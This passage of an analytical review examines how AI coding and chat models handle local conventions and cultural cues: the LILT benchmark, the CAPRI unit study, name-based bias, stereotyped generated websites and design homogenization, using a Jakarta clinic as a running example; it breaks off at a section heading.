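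The comparison with English is weaker than it looks because the two sets define "hard" differently. In Terminal-Bench-LILT, a task is hard if the six models in the study passed fewer than a third of their combined 30 attempts. The three models in the reasoning test were among those six, so they were bound to score badly on tasks chosen because the six usually failed them. The paper that introduced Terminal-Bench appeared in January 2026, before any of the three models was released. Terminal-Bench's hard tasks are probably ones that older models failed, and newer models can be expected to solve many of them.

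The same thing would happen with two equally difficult quizzes about France and Peru if someone kept only the Peru questions that today's model gets wrong and the France questions that last year's model got wrong. Today's model would do much better on the France questions.

The selection also makes reasoning look less useful. The models had already used reasoning in the main experiment, so the hard group excludes tasks they could reliably solve that way. With 19 tasks, a moderate improvement could also go undetected.

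### Why the score is not a failure rate

The benchmark's tasks are not a random sample of what programmers ask for, so the best model's 63.1% pass rate does not show how often it gets local conventions wrong in ordinary use. Candidates who wanted to write tasks first had to pass what LILT (2026), in its announcement of the benchmark, calls an "LLM-breaking assessment", which required them to design tasks that challenge language models. Fewer than 10% passed. The final reviewers then selected a balance of easy and difficult tasks, so their choices partly determined the average score.

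Suppose one in twenty of a Turkish developer's requests depends on a local convention, and the model fails 37% of those. It would then get a local convention wrong in fewer than 2% of all requests. The real figure could be lower, since most requests that involve a convention are probably easier than tasks designed to challenge a model. On the other hand, the people who wrote the tasks knew what they wanted and described the rest of the job precisely. A clinic owner would give the model much less information and might never notice the second account.

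Scores on other benchmarks don't provide a baseline either, because the LILT tasks look harder than one version of Terminal-Bench and easier than a later one. On version 2.1, with the agent program that Kim and colleagues used, GPT-5.5 scores 78.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 74.6%, about 15 points more than on the LILT tasks. With a different agent program, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.9% on version 2.1 and 21.1% on the harder version 3.0.

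A fairer comparison would pair each local task with an English one of the same difficulty. LILT's *The Hidden AI Coding Gap* (2026) does this for two tasks, giving GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 five attempts each at every version. The first task is to write a program that sends customers a payment notice. The models passed all 15 attempts in English and 1 of 15 in Korean. The second is to write a program that draws a bar chart from a file of costs. The models passed 11 of 15 attempts in English and 2 of 15 in Arabic, where the file used an old encoding and the letters had to join correctly.

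The Korean failures came from particles, short endings that show a noun's role in the sentence. The object of a verb takes 를 after a vowel and 을 after a consonant, so coffee is 커피를 and a book is 책을. A program that adds the same ending to every product will get many of them wrong. Unicode arranges Korean syllables so regularly that one line of Python can choose correctly:

```python
particle = "를" if (ord(noun[-1]) - 0xAC00) % 28 == 0 else "을"
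```

The line uses the last syllable's position in the Unicode table to check whether the syllable ends in a vowel. The code is short, so the hard part is realising that the program needs it.

But the English notice has no such rule, so the Korean task is harder as well as less familiar. A closer English equivalent might require the program to choose between "a" and "an" before each product name, without the instruction mentioning it. If models passed that version and failed the Korean one, the case for an English bias would be stronger. LILT also picked the two tasks to illustrate a problem it offers to solve, so they are probably not typical.

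Kim and colleagues report no pass rate for human programmers, either. The tests are supposed to check only what a local programmer would know, and reviewers judged whether they met that standard. Nobody reports having given the tasks to Turkish or Czech programmers who had not written them. Some of those programmers might also forget the dotless "ı", which would suggest that the task is difficult for everyone. Outsiders can't easily check this because LILT has published only a sample of the tasks.

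### Results for newer models

LILT has since tested newer models on a slightly larger set of 324 tasks. Its undated results page lists Claude Opus 5 first with 73.7%, followed by Gemini 3.8 Flash with 67.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 64.5%. Claude Opus 5 is 13.5 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, which has 60.2%, while GPT-5.6 Sol is only 1.5 points ahead of GPT-5.5.

The page has no results for Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, which held the top two places in Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) on 1 October with more than 87% each. Today's best models may therefore do better on local conventions than these figures suggest. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.8% in the same ranking and still failed more than a third of its attempts at the LILT tasks.

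## What changes when the model knows or guesses who the user is

A one-line request lacks the local files that guided models in the LILT coding tasks, but the user may still reveal a name or a phone number. A detail that hints at the user's background is a *cultural cue*. To test how models respond to cues, researchers change only the details about the user and compare the results.

A model can ignore a good cue about the user and give a French clinic its prices in dollars. It can also infer too much from a weak cue and design an app for Mexican families because the owner is called Maria. Researchers have found both faults, but more often in chat answers than in software.

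### Recognising the country but using the wrong unit

*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) studied the first fault with CAPRI, a set of 4,992 invented conversations in English. Each conversation comes with a picture and ends with a question about it. The users come from ten countries: Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only the cues change from country to country.

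In one conversation, a customer asks for help with a thermometer marked in both Fahrenheit and Celsius, and the chatbot asks for a name and phone number. The customer replies either as Antoine, with the French number 06 12 34 56 78, or as James, with the American number (302) 555-0182, and then asks what temperature the thermometer shows. A good answer gives Antoine degrees Celsius and James degrees Fahrenheit. The scoring checks only the unit. Other conversations use postcodes, date formats, newspapers or the local mains voltage as cues.

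Miao and colleagues chose units because they are standardised within a country, which makes them safer to adapt than social norms and means most questions have a right answer. Users ask about a temperature, distance, speed, room size or price in 3,672 of the conversations. The researchers tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemma 4 from Google, Qwen3-VL from Alibaba and Llama 3.2 from Meta, some in several sizes. They asked each model to name the user's country and, in a separate run, to answer the user's question. The prompt for the second task included an instruction to suit the answer to the user's cultural background.

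Without cues, the models almost never named the right country, and they used the right unit 30–60% of the time. With one cue, they named the right country about 80% of the time, but their choice of unit improved far less. With two cues, they named nearly every country correctly but still often chose the wrong unit. When users said outright where they were from, the gap narrowed for every model except Llama.

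A model can score well on units without noticing a cue, because metric units are right for most of the ten countries. With CAPRI's mix of topics and countries, a program that always answered in metric units and dollars would be right about 74% of the time. Prices, and measurements for American and British users, are therefore the better test of whether a model adapts.

A short instruction to work out the user's background before answering closed most of the gap in the larger models. The best models then chose the right unit at least as often as they named the right country. Reasoning without the instruction helped less, and a clear gap remained in the smaller models even with it. The largest Gemma model explicitly linked the user's background to its choice of unit in 93% of its reasoning texts, compared with 3% for the smallest.

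So the models had often learned where the user was from and which unit people use there, but didn't combine the two facts. The requirement about niqabs that appeared in only one run of the Saudi study may be another example of information a model has learned but doesn't reliably use.

Miao and colleagues also gave the conversations to people who had lived in the countries for at least five years, and 91% of their answers used the expected unit. Several gave room sizes in *jō* or *pyeong*, traditional units of floor area in Japan and Korea. No model used these units, and the answer key doesn't include them.

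CAPRI tests models' answers but not the code they write. A model that quotes Antoine a price in euros might still write him a booking app with dollars as the built-in currency. Telling a coding agent to infer the user's background first is easy to try, but this experiment can't show whether it works.

### What models assume without a cue

When a conversation contained no cues, the models most often declined to name a country. When they did name one, it was usually the United States. The smaller Qwen model declined to name a country, while the larger one named the United States 94% of the time.

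Yet the units were mostly metric, not American. Only prices followed American usage, and Gemini gave them in dollars every time. A clinic app built on these defaults would record temperatures in Celsius and charge in dollars. That would suit Ecuador, but not Jakarta, where people pay in rupiah, or Chicago, where most people use Fahrenheit.

Word counts explain only part of this. In a large collection of web text, "USD" appears 113 million times, about twice as often as the other tested currencies combined. But room sizes appear about equally often in metric and imperial units, and around 70% of speeds are given in imperial units. The counts therefore don't predict a general preference for metric units.

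The language of the request is also a cue. Miao and colleagues translated the 63 price conversations into Korean, French and Portuguese and gave them to the larger Qwen model. Without other cues, the model now identified the country almost every time but still gave 29% of prices in dollars. With two further cues, this fell to 5%. A request in Indonesian might therefore help the clinic in Jakarta get prices in rupiah, but wouldn't guarantee them.

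### Changes that are not adaptation

The other 1,320 conversations in CAPRI call for vaguer descriptions, such as whether a clock shows afternoon or evening, or whether a basket holds "some" or "half" of the eggs. These questions have no right answer, so Miao and colleagues measured how often cues changed the model's choice. The average was 3% to 9%, depending on the model and the type of cue.

Some of these changes had little to do with the particular country. In a set of clock pictures, a single cue changed one of Gemini's answers from "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries. In another example, Gemini changed "some" eggs to "half" for a user called Lucas who mentioned samba, but went back to "some" when the user said "I am from Brazil". A model can respond to a cue without responding to what it means, so a difference between two users' results doesn't show that either result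 suits its user better.

### What a first name changes

A first name is a common cue and a poor one. Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Presumed Cultural Identity*, tested 900 first names from 30 countries. They told a model the user's name and then asked for suggestions about food, clothing or traditions. Another model judged whether each answer leaned towards a particular country, and agreed with human judges on 95% of a sample of 300. Pawar and colleagues calculated the effect of a name as

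effect = share of answers that lean towards the name's country − the same share when the user gives no name

If 5% of clothing suggestions lean towards Korea when the user gives no name and 50% do when the user gives a Korean name, the effect is 45 percentage points. With Llama 3.1, the effect was between 40 and 50 points for Korean and Russian names. It was slightly negative for Irish, Brazilian and Philippine names, meaning those users got fewer suggestions from their own country than users who gave no name. Most names had little influence, and a small number accounted for much of the effect. The other open models (from Mistral, DeepSeek and Cohere) and GPT-4o-mini showed similar patterns, though the strength varied.

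Many names are common in several countries, but the models tended to favour one or two of them. For Maria, 11.5% of answers leaned towards Mexico, 9.1% towards the United States and 9.0% towards Italy, but only 2.0% towards Peru and 0.8% towards Portugal. For James, 12.2% leaned towards the United States and 0.6% towards Canada. People may also have a name from one culture but grow up in another. A model that guesses from the name will therefore be wrong about some users even if it has learned exactly where each name is common.

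### Earlier tests of bias inside programs

Research on bias in generated code began with a different question, namely whether the program itself treats people unfairly. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Testing and Mitigation in LLM-based Code Generation*, gave five models 334 tasks that involved judging people's income, their suitability for a job or their eligibility for health insurance. The prompts listed personal details that the program could use, including age, gender, race and region. A program counted as biased if changing one of these sensitive details, with everything else equal, changed its output:

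f(other details, region = A) ≠ f(other details, region = B)

Between 13% and 49% of the programs were biased by gender, depending on the model. GPT-4 Turbo wrote age-biased programs in 52% of tasks on the first attempt and in 84% at least once over five attempts. Prompts that only asked for unbiased code reduced bias somewhat. When the researchers also gave GPT-4 the bias test results and told it to fix the program, the share with any bias fell from 60% to as little as 5%. These models are now old, and inviting the models to use any of the listed details probably made bias more likely.

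*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) describes the tasks used in earlier work as artificial, such as completing a function to find "disgusting people" by ethnicity. Researchers have since moved to longer programs and new benchmarks, and have begun to vary the person who asks for the code instead of the people the code classifies.

Huang and colleagues' rule makes sense for hiring, but it would reject correct code in a booking app:

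```python
def is_open(day, country):
    weekend = {"SA": ("Fri", "Sat"), "DE": ("Sat", "Sun")}
    return day not in weekend[country]
```

A function that closes a clinic on Fridays in Saudi Arabia and opens it on Fridays in Germany correctly follows each country's weekend. It still counts as biased by region, because changing only the country changes the output. A test of cultural fit has to distinguish the right differences from the wrong ones.

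### Websites for Emily and Robert

*Biased or Personalized?* (Entezami and Endres, 2026) tested requests that included personal details unrelated to the task. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 built 800 websites in total, half of them personal pages and half online shops. Each request began with the name and age of one of 20 invented users, or *personas*, such as Emily, 24, or Robert, 71. There were five young women, five older women, five young men and five older men. Each model built ten websites per persona for each task, always in a new chat.

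All the names were among the most popular in the United States for the persona's decade of birth. The study therefore didn't vary nationality or ethnicity, and its findings concern stereotypes about age and gender.

The requests for personal pages mentioned no hobbies or skills, so the models made them up. The table shows some of DeepSeek's choices in a sample of 15 websites per group that the researchers examined by hand.

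| Feature | Young men | Older men | Young women | Older women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodworking as a skill | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Knitting or crochet as a skill | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Web development as a skill | 14 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Writing as a skill | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Dark blue in the design | 14 | 15 | 4 | 2 |
| Purple in the design | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 |

Entezami and Endres report effect sizes (Cramér's V) between 0.37 and 0.45 for these rows, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. These values look too low. DeepSeek listed woodworking for every older man and nobody else, so the usual formula would give woodworking a value of 1.

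The models also included different sections on the pages. Across both models, half of the young men's websites in the sample had a contact section, compared with a fifth of the young women's. This difference is easier to overlook than an invented hobby, but it could matter more to someone looking for work.

The code also differed, but the differences depended on the model and the task. GPT-4.1 wrote an average of 100 lines of CSS, the code that controls a page's appearance, for younger people's personal pages and 77 for older people's. The reported effect size of 0.67 means that a random younger person's page would have more CSS than a random older person's about 84% of the time. DeepSeek showed no reliable difference on that task, but its online shops had an average of 5.5 files for men and 4.3 for women (effect size 0.35), and older people got more code than younger ones. GPT-4.1's shops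 showed no reliable differences.

A shop with more files isn't necessarily better, so these figures don't show that women got worse software. The statistical tests treated the websites as independent, although ten came from each persona, so one unusual name could influence a small average difference. It couldn't produce the 15-to-0 splits in the table.

In a second study, Entezami and Endres watched 20 people aged 19 to 36 build personal websites with their own ChatGPT accounts. Thirteen noticed personalised content, such as details from a CV they had once shared, but none mentioned personalised design or code. They conclude that people may overlook personalisation of design and code. But the participants couldn't see what ChatGPT would have built for somebody else, and the study didn't show that it had adapted their designs. The three people who didn't ask for particular colours all got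 blue and white, which looks more like a generic default.

The study gives better evidence that people keep what the model gives them. Of the ten participants who started without a plan, seven kept ChatGPT's first layout. Another ten first had seven minutes to sketch their ideas, and six of them ended up with multi-page websites. A clinic owner who has never thought about how patients register is in a similar position to the participants without a plan.

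### Programming puzzles and the developer's nationality

Gupta and colleagues did vary nationality. They gave the model 1,055 Python puzzles from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark drawn from programming contests, and described the background of the developer it was assisting. The 18 personas combined three nationalities (Brazilian, Indian and Spanish), three genders (woman, man and non-binary) and two levels of experience (one year and seven years). A neutral version gave no background. The study did not vary ethnicity within a country.

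The puzzles have nothing to do with culture, so the answers don't need to reflect the developer's nationality. Although the prompts were in English, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro included a greeting such as "Hola" or "Namaste" in about 65% of its answers and at least four words of the persona's native language in about a third. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, almost never used such greetings but wrote in the native language in a quarter of its answers. The researchers tried five ways of describing the developer and chose the one that produced the most such references, so ordinary use would probably produce fewer.

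A code comment in Spanish may help a developer in Madrid, or it may annoy English-speaking colleagues who maintain the code. Using "Namaste" is a guess even when the model is right that the user is Indian, because many Indians have a first language other than Hindi.

Gemini solved 67.6% of the puzzles with the neutral prompt and an average of 66.0% with a persona. After correction for the number of comparisons, its score was significantly lower with only one persona, an Indian non-binary developer with one year of experience (64.0%). GPT-OSS improved with personas, from 36.7% to an average of 41.2%, and all 18 improvements were significant.

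GPT-OSS may have improved with a persona mostly because it left fewer answers unfinished. It ran out of space on 275 puzzles with the neutral prompt and on an average of about 203 with a persona. The published percentages add up only if each unfinished answer counts as a failure. Of the puzzles it finished, GPT-OSS solved about 50% with the neutral prompt and 51% with a persona. The comparison isn't exact, since the finished puzzles weren't always the same ones, but it leaves little evidence that a persona made the model better at programming.

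The abstract calls the effects on maintainability negligible, but the detailed results for Gemini contradict this. On Cliff's delta, which runs from −1 to 1 with 0 meaning no difference, the worst result was −0.52, for a Spanish woman with one year of experience. A program written for her would score lower than a neutral one in about 76% of random pairings. Experience mattered more than nationality, with an average of −0.42 for junior developers and −0.19 for senior ones. Gemini may have written longer, more explanatory code for beginners, which lowers the maintainability score but could still be what they need. GPT-OSS showed no significant effect.

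Neither study of generated software tested whether it suits people from different countries. One had models generate websites but used only American names, and the other varied nationality on puzzles whose correct answers didn't depend on it.

### When a cue is good enough

Whether a model should act on a cue depends on how likely the guess is to be right and what happens if it is wrong. Let *p* be the chance that an adapted choice suits the user, *b* the benefit if it does and *c* the harm if it doesn't. Adapting is worthwhile if

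p × b > (1 − p) × c, or equivalently p > c / (b + c)

Suppose a model infers from a phone number that a clinic is 90% likely to be in France. Nearly every French clinic charges in euros, so *p*, the probability that euros are the right choice, is also about 90%. If the guess is wrong, the owner sees the euro sign on the first screen and changes a setting. Even if changing it is as much trouble as a correct guess would have saved, the model should use euros because *p* is above the 50% needed to justify the guess.

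Suppose a model is 90% sure that a clinic is in Lima, and that 60% of patients there want a relative to see the reason for their visits (an invented figure). If the app gives relatives access automatically, the chance *p* that a patient wants this is only 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. A wrong guess could reveal a pregnancy or an illness that a patient wanted to hide. If that harm is ten times the benefit, *p* has to exceed 91% to justify automatic access. Better cues about the country wouldn't be enough, because even complete certainty would raise *p* only to 60%.

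Cues are also evidence of different things. A phone number or postcode usually indicates where the clinic operates, which matters for its currency and public holidays. The owner's name gives some information about the owner's family history but very little about the patients. This matters more for software than for chat, where the person asking usually also uses the answer. Real cues can also conflict. In CAPRI, every cue in a conversation points to the same country, but a real user named Antoine may have an American phone number.

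*Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (Entezami, Lan and Endres, 2026) tested how three models assigned 28 imaginary students to four software teams. With only names in the prompt, the odds of GPT-5.2 choosing interface design over core development were 20 times higher for South Korean names than for Chinese ones. When the prompt described skills that fitted two of the teams, the three models chose one of those two in 99% of cases. GPT-5.2 then showed only one significant difference by nationality, although gender still influenced all three models. The study tested assigning people rather than writing software, but it suggests that stating the facts reduces the influence of a name without always removing it.

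Ignoring cues also creates extra work for the same people each time. An owner in Jakarta has to correct the dollar sign in every new project, which an owner in Chicago never has to do. This is a good reason to adapt currencies, date formats and weekends when there is strong evidence of the user's location. Pawar and colleagues argue that models should also tell users what they have assumed.

The app can let each patient choose a family helper, but if that option is off by default and hidden in a settings menu, the app still favours patients who manage alone. Asking at registration instead would take each patient a few seconds, though the model would have to include the question unprompted or raise it with the clinic.

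## Sameness in AI-generated websites and interfaces

When a clinic owner asks a model for a booking app, the model also determines the layout, colours, typefaces, pictures and tone of the text. *Homogenization* means that outputs for different people and purposes become more alike. Researchers have measured how similar generated websites are, but no study seems to have compared those generated for different countries.

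### From a prompt to a website

*Vibe coding* means building software by describing it to a model in ordinary language instead of writing code. *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into six stages. The table applies these stages to the clinic.

| Stage | What the owner does | What happens to the design |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Choice of tool | Opens ChatGPT or a specialised tool such as Lovable | The tool may bring its own templates and components |
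| 1. Prompt | Types "a friendly website for my clinic" | Everything the prompt leaves out stays open |
| 2. Code | Waits | The model chooses the layout, colours, typefaces, pictures and wording |
| 3. Preview | Looks at the page | The choices appear as a finished design |
| 4. Feedback | Asks for changes, such as a bigger heading | Whatever the owner doesn't mention usually stays |
| 5. Publication (optional) | Puts the site online | The remaining defaults reach the patients |

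Most defaults enter at stage 2, but Shin and colleagues consider stages 1 and 4 the most important for preventing sameness, because that is when the owner can still influence the design.

People don't make full use of either stage. In *One Tool, One Taste?* (Boussioux, Zhao and Cho, 2026), nine graduate students recorded themselves thinking aloud while building websites. In the eight rounds where the researchers could compare speech with prompts, students voiced 38 wishes but typed only 27 of them. One wish they left out was to avoid AI-generated images. Later prompts mostly asked for small adjustments or repairs. Only 15 of the students' 440 spoken judgements concerned originality, and they gave no opinion of the result after 14 of 54 prompts. These counts are rough because an AI model did the first analysis of the recordings and people had not finished checking it.

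### Why people may keep the first design

Shin and colleagues' paper is a risk analysis. They didn't measure how similar the tools' websites are. They reviewed 13 academic papers and 50 informal sources, such as blog posts and forum threads, and the lead author spent a week trying six tools. They then used categories from earlier research to work out what could go wrong at each stage, and arrived at seven types of harm:

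- *Representational harms*: a dominant, often Western look crowds out others, or the site's content repeats stereotypes.
- *Quality-of-service harms*: the code doesn't work and the owner can't repair it.
- *Cognitive and well-being harms*: the owner becomes confused or loses confidence.
- *Loss of agency and interpretability*: the owner accepts code that they can't understand or edit.
- *Allocative and opportunity harms*: the owner wastes time or becomes fixed on the first design.
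- *Technical and professional harms*: the site has insecure code, runs up unexpected bills or violates copyright.
- *Interpersonal and social harms*: the owner learns alone, or colleagues struggle to maintain the site.

Homogenization belongs to the first type, and Shin and colleagues argue that the other types reinforce it. For example, if every change to the clinic's site risks breaking the booking form, the owner may stop asking for changes and keep the generic design. This explanation is plausible, but the sources support only part of it. A blogger's complaint that a tool undid its own repairs is evidence that people get frustrated, but it doesn't show that their frustration leads to more similar websites.

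### How similar generated websites are

Boussioux and colleagues measured similarity among 73 websites from the same course, each for a different real business. The businesses included taco trucks, a school in India and a Saudi industrial contractor. The course recommended Lovable but allowed other tools, and the grading rewarded designs that avoided "generic AI aesthetics".

Many sites still had the same features. More than half used one of two typefaces for their headings, and half used the typeface Inter. The most common layout, a large banner above a grid of equal cards, appeared on 21 sites, including those of two IT firms and a barber. One grouping method put 64 of the 73 sites into six styles, though other settings gave three to twelve. Knowing the kind of business removed only about a fifth of the uncertainty about which style a site had.

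The researchers also calculated an "effective number" of designs. An image model compared screenshots of the homepages and gave each pair a similarity score, with 1 for identical pages and about 0 for pages with nothing in common. Their measure, the order-2 Vendi score, can be written as

effective number = n² / Σ sᵢⱼ²

In this formula, n is the number of sites and sᵢⱼ is the similarity of sites i and j. The sum covers every combination of i and j, including each site with itself. The result would be 1 if all 73 sites were identical and 73 if they had nothing in common. The actual result was 12.

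The low count of 12 designs for 73 businesses partly reflects the measure, which barely grows as more sites are added. The count corresponds to a typical similarity of about 0.27, and at that level even a thousand sites would count as only 14 designs. Human-made websites might score just as low. The study didn't include any for comparison, but Boussioux and colleagues plan to.

Neither the students' satisfaction with the AI nor their sense of control was detectably related to how unusual their sites were.

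The prompts explain only part of the sameness. For each of 100 prompts, Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic (2026), in *Mine, Sample, Render*, had GPT-5.5 build ten pages with the same content. On a similar measure, the ten pages counted as only 2.4 designs on average. They then picked design features at random, with probabilities based on how often the features occurred in a collection of web pages, and told the model to use them. This raised the number to 3.5 with features from realistic pages and 4.1 with features from simple artificial ones. Since the artificial pages produced more variety, a higher score doesn't mean the designs are closer to real websites or suit anyone better.

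Other developers treat sameness as a known problem. *InfiniteWeb* (2026), a system that builds practice websites for training AI agents, gives its model screenshots of real websites as style references. *WebViSE* (2026), a project to improve website generation, includes instructions not to use dark or neon colours by default, and not to replace them with beige or cream, which would create another default.

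Evidence that *different* tools produce similar designs is weaker. *Design Theater* (Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues, 2026) gave 24 design tasks to ChatGPT, Claude, Firebase Studio, v0 and Bolt. It concludes that the tools converge in appearance and layout because the average differences between pairs of tools fell within a narrow range. But this shows only that the pairs differed by similar amounts, and those amounts could all be large. The study also had no human-made designs for comparison, and it told every tool to avoid outside libraries, which may have reduced variety.

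### Familiar layouts and older trends

Websites were already becoming more alike before generative AI. Imteyaz and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Goree and others, which found that websites grew more similar after 2007 and that differences in layout fell by over 30%. This happened mainly because developers adopted shared libraries and frameworks. Shin and colleagues also acknowledge that frameworks such as Bootstrap and Tailwind, which supply ready-made styles, had made websites more alike before generative AI. Without AI, a small clinic would probably have used a template, so it is fairer to compare its AI-generated site with a template than with a professional designer's work.

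Familiar layouts can also help people, because a patient who has used other websites knows where to look for the menu and the booking button. Boussioux and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to like typical product designs at first sight, while unusual designs gain appeal with repeated exposure. That research, which included car sales, doesn't show how quickly patients find a button.

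Users also differ in what they find familiar. In one of Shin and colleagues' examples, models designed a minimalist website for a Japanese retailer and justified the look as a Japanese preference, but the paper cites earlier research suggesting that Japanese web design favours pages dense with information. One example can't show how often models make this mistake, but it shows that an explanation can mention the user's culture and still be wrong.

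Such explanations may not match the page. Imteyaz and colleagues compared the explanations from the five tools with the pages the tools built. They gave each claim 1 point if the page fully matched it and half a point if the page partly matched it, and the average was 0.75.

### Designs for a particular group of users

Models do change a design when the prompt describes its users. In *Qualitative Evaluation of LLM-Designed GUI* (2026), Sawicki, Leś and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3-mini-high to design a support chat for two kinds of smartphone user. The version for a technology student had bright colours, small text fields and the language label "EN/PL". The version for a senior academic had neutral colours, larger text and the label "English/Polish".

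Larger text may well help older users, but the muted colours seem to come from a stereotype, like the woodworking that DeepSeek added to older men's websites. Some of the differences may also be due to chance. In the first test, the same OpenAI model designed the chat three times from one prompt, and the experts gave the three versions 51%, 63% and 71% of the possible points. The second test presents only one design for each group. It didn't vary country or culture, and no students or academics tried the designs.

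Liu, Sra and Xiao (2026), in *ALIGNUI*, gave the model data about users' preferences so that it had less to guess. They had 50 people try several controls for eight image-editing tasks, including sliders, preset buttons and colour wheels. Participants chose the most predictable control, the most efficient one or the best one for exploring, which produced 720 preferences in total. For a new task, GPT-4o followed these steps:

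1. Find similar tasks in the data.
2. Find which controls people preferred for the quality the user wants, such as efficiency.
3. Choose suitable controls and write the code for them.

The researchers tested this method on six new tasks with 72 or 78 other people (the paper gives both numbers). Overall, participants preferred the controls chosen with the data to those GPT-4o chose without it. They also saw the model's reasons for each choice, and may have found reasons that referred to other users' preferences more convincing.

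The study covered only the type of control, not layout or colour, and all the preferences came from English speakers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people from other cultures may prefer different colours and layouts. If developers used these data everywhere, users in Jakarta would get controls that English speakers like. The method could instead use preferences collected in Jakarta. A small local survey might be enough, because ten responses per question, rather than 30, gave reasonable results on some tasks.

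### Questions before the design

Shin and colleagues propose *productive friction* as a remedy for homogenization. The tool would pause to question the owner's assumptions and show alternatives, instead of producing a finished website as fast as possible. They describe how this might work at three levels.

Their example for an individual is a café owner in São Paulo. A model might give the café the muted colours and minimalist layout of coffee shops everywhere. With productive friction, the tool would first ask what atmosphere the owner wants and show several collections of images, such as bright patterns or styles from the city's architectural history.

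In a company, the tool would read the brand guidelines and point out where a draft departs from them, for example by using rounded corners when the company uses sharp edges. For the web as a whole, tools would offer a library of styles that communities oversee. Each website would carry a label naming its chosen style, so that developers training later models could tell deliberate designs from defaults. Shin and colleagues worry that models trained on many generic websites would produce even less variety.

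The alternatives could introduce stereotypes of their own. Outsiders often associate Brazil with bright patterns, but a café owner in São Paulo may prefer the minimalist look, so the tool should include it among the options. A clinic's tool would also have to ask whether relatives book for patients, because questions about appearance don't cover that.

The pauses need not add much time. In Boussioux and colleagues' recordings, students spent 73 of the 119 minutes of generation time waiting, and a tool could use some of that time to ask questions. Neither team tested whether questions lead to more varied or more suitable websites. Shin and colleagues tried six tools and note only one, Replit, that asked for more detail when a prompt was too short.

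### Looking alike and failing a user

Clinic websites in Jakarta and Chicago can both have a blue banner and a row of cards without harming anyone. A Jakarta clinic's website with batik patterns and a required last-name field would look more local than a generic site that accepts single names, but it would serve the clinic's patients worse.

The students in Boussioux and colleagues' study showed their websites to the businesses and potential customers. In 65 feedback sessions, owners asked for correct opening hours and working links, and customers asked for the sites to be easier to use. Nobody asked for a site that looked less like others. But these people were seeing the sites for the first time, and a business may lose customers later if nobody remembers its website.

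Appearance can also mislead users. American charts usually show rising share prices in green, while charts in mainland China usually show them in red. A model that uses the American colours for Chinese investors could make a gain look like a loss.

Many failures don't appear in a screenshot. Imteyaz and colleagues checked interfaces against 16 principles of interaction, such as letting users undo a step and preventing errors. ChatGPT's designs met six, and the other four tools each met one or none, though the ban on outside libraries made the principles harder to meet. The critical errors in Sawicki and colleagues' mock-ups included an incomplete Polish translation.

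Translation can also break a layout. A button wide enough for "Book" may be too narrow for the German "Termin vereinbaren". Arabic runs from right to left, so the whole page usually has to be mirrored. Whether this works can depend on one line of CSS:

```css
.menu { margin-left: 2rem; }          /* gap stays on the left in Arabic */
.menu { margin-inline-start: 2rem; }  /* gap moves to the right in Arabic */
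```

In English, both lines produce the same page, so comparing English screenshots can't show which website will work for Arabic readers. None of these studies reports results for right-to-left pages or longer translations, and none asked users in several countries to rate the same designs.

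## Tests of ways to get culturally fitting software

To get an app that fits its patients, the owner of the Jakarta clinic can describe them in the request, answer the model's questions, test the program with local names and phone numbers, or let local people try a draft. Researchers have tested parts of these remedies, but only in software experiments that didn't involve culture and in culture experiments that involved emails and emotions.

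### Describing the users in the request

Coding agents can read a file of project instructions at the start of each session, so the owner has to write down the local facts only once. Here is the original request, followed by a version for an invented clinic in Jakarta:

```text
BEFORE
Build an appointment booking app for my clinic.

AFTER
Build an appointment booking app for my clinic in Jakarta, Indonesia.

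The software should show all screens and messages in Indonesian, prices in rupiah, and times in Jakarta time. It should use one required field for the full name and accept one-word names. It should also accept mobile numbers of different lengths, with or without +62.

We open Monday to Saturday. Staff must be able to close any day at short notice, because the date of some holidays is only certain the evening before.

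People
- Several patients may share one mobile number.
- The person who books may not be the patient. Record both.
- Each patient decides whether a helper may see the reason for a visit.
  Hide it until the patient has decided.
- Patients may ask for a male or a female doctor. Never guess this.
- Text messages give the time of a visit but not the reason.
```

A model could probably work out most of the formats from the word "Jakarta", but not the rules about people.

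The closest test of naming the audience in a prompt comes from translation. Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, had GPT-4.5 translate five workplace emails from American English into Japanese. A plain prompt only asked for a translation. An audience prompt added that an American employee was writing to a Japanese supervisor, and an etiquette prompt also explained Japanese business customs. Fifty native speakers rated how appropriate the tone was. The plain prompt scored 5.52 out of 7, the audience prompt 5.72 and the etiquette prompt 5.83. The difference between the audience and etiquette prompts could be due to chance.

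With the plain prompt, the model kept the supervisor's first name and added a Japanese honorific. With the audience prompt, it used the family name, as Japanese etiquette requires. The model had learned the custom but applied it only when the prompt mentioned the reader.

Tenzer and colleagues conclude that even one line of cultural context helps. However, their audience prompt also told the model to act as an expert in Japanese etiquette and use a respectful tone, so naming the reader's country alone might have helped less. They expect short prompts to work less well for cultures that are rare in the training data.

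A specification can only include what its author knows. An owner who has never noticed that families share phones won't write a requirement about shared numbers. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. Sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time when the user seemed to be a novice at the task, compared with 28–33% when the user seemed to have at least intermediate expertise. Expertise here means knowing the subject, so an accountant who can't program but can list the rules a script must enforce counts as an expert.

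By that standard, the receptionist may write a better specification for the clinic than a programmer would. But the link between expertise and success may be weaker than it looks, because a model rated both from the same transcripts and treated precise instructions as a sign of expertise.

### Letting the agent ask

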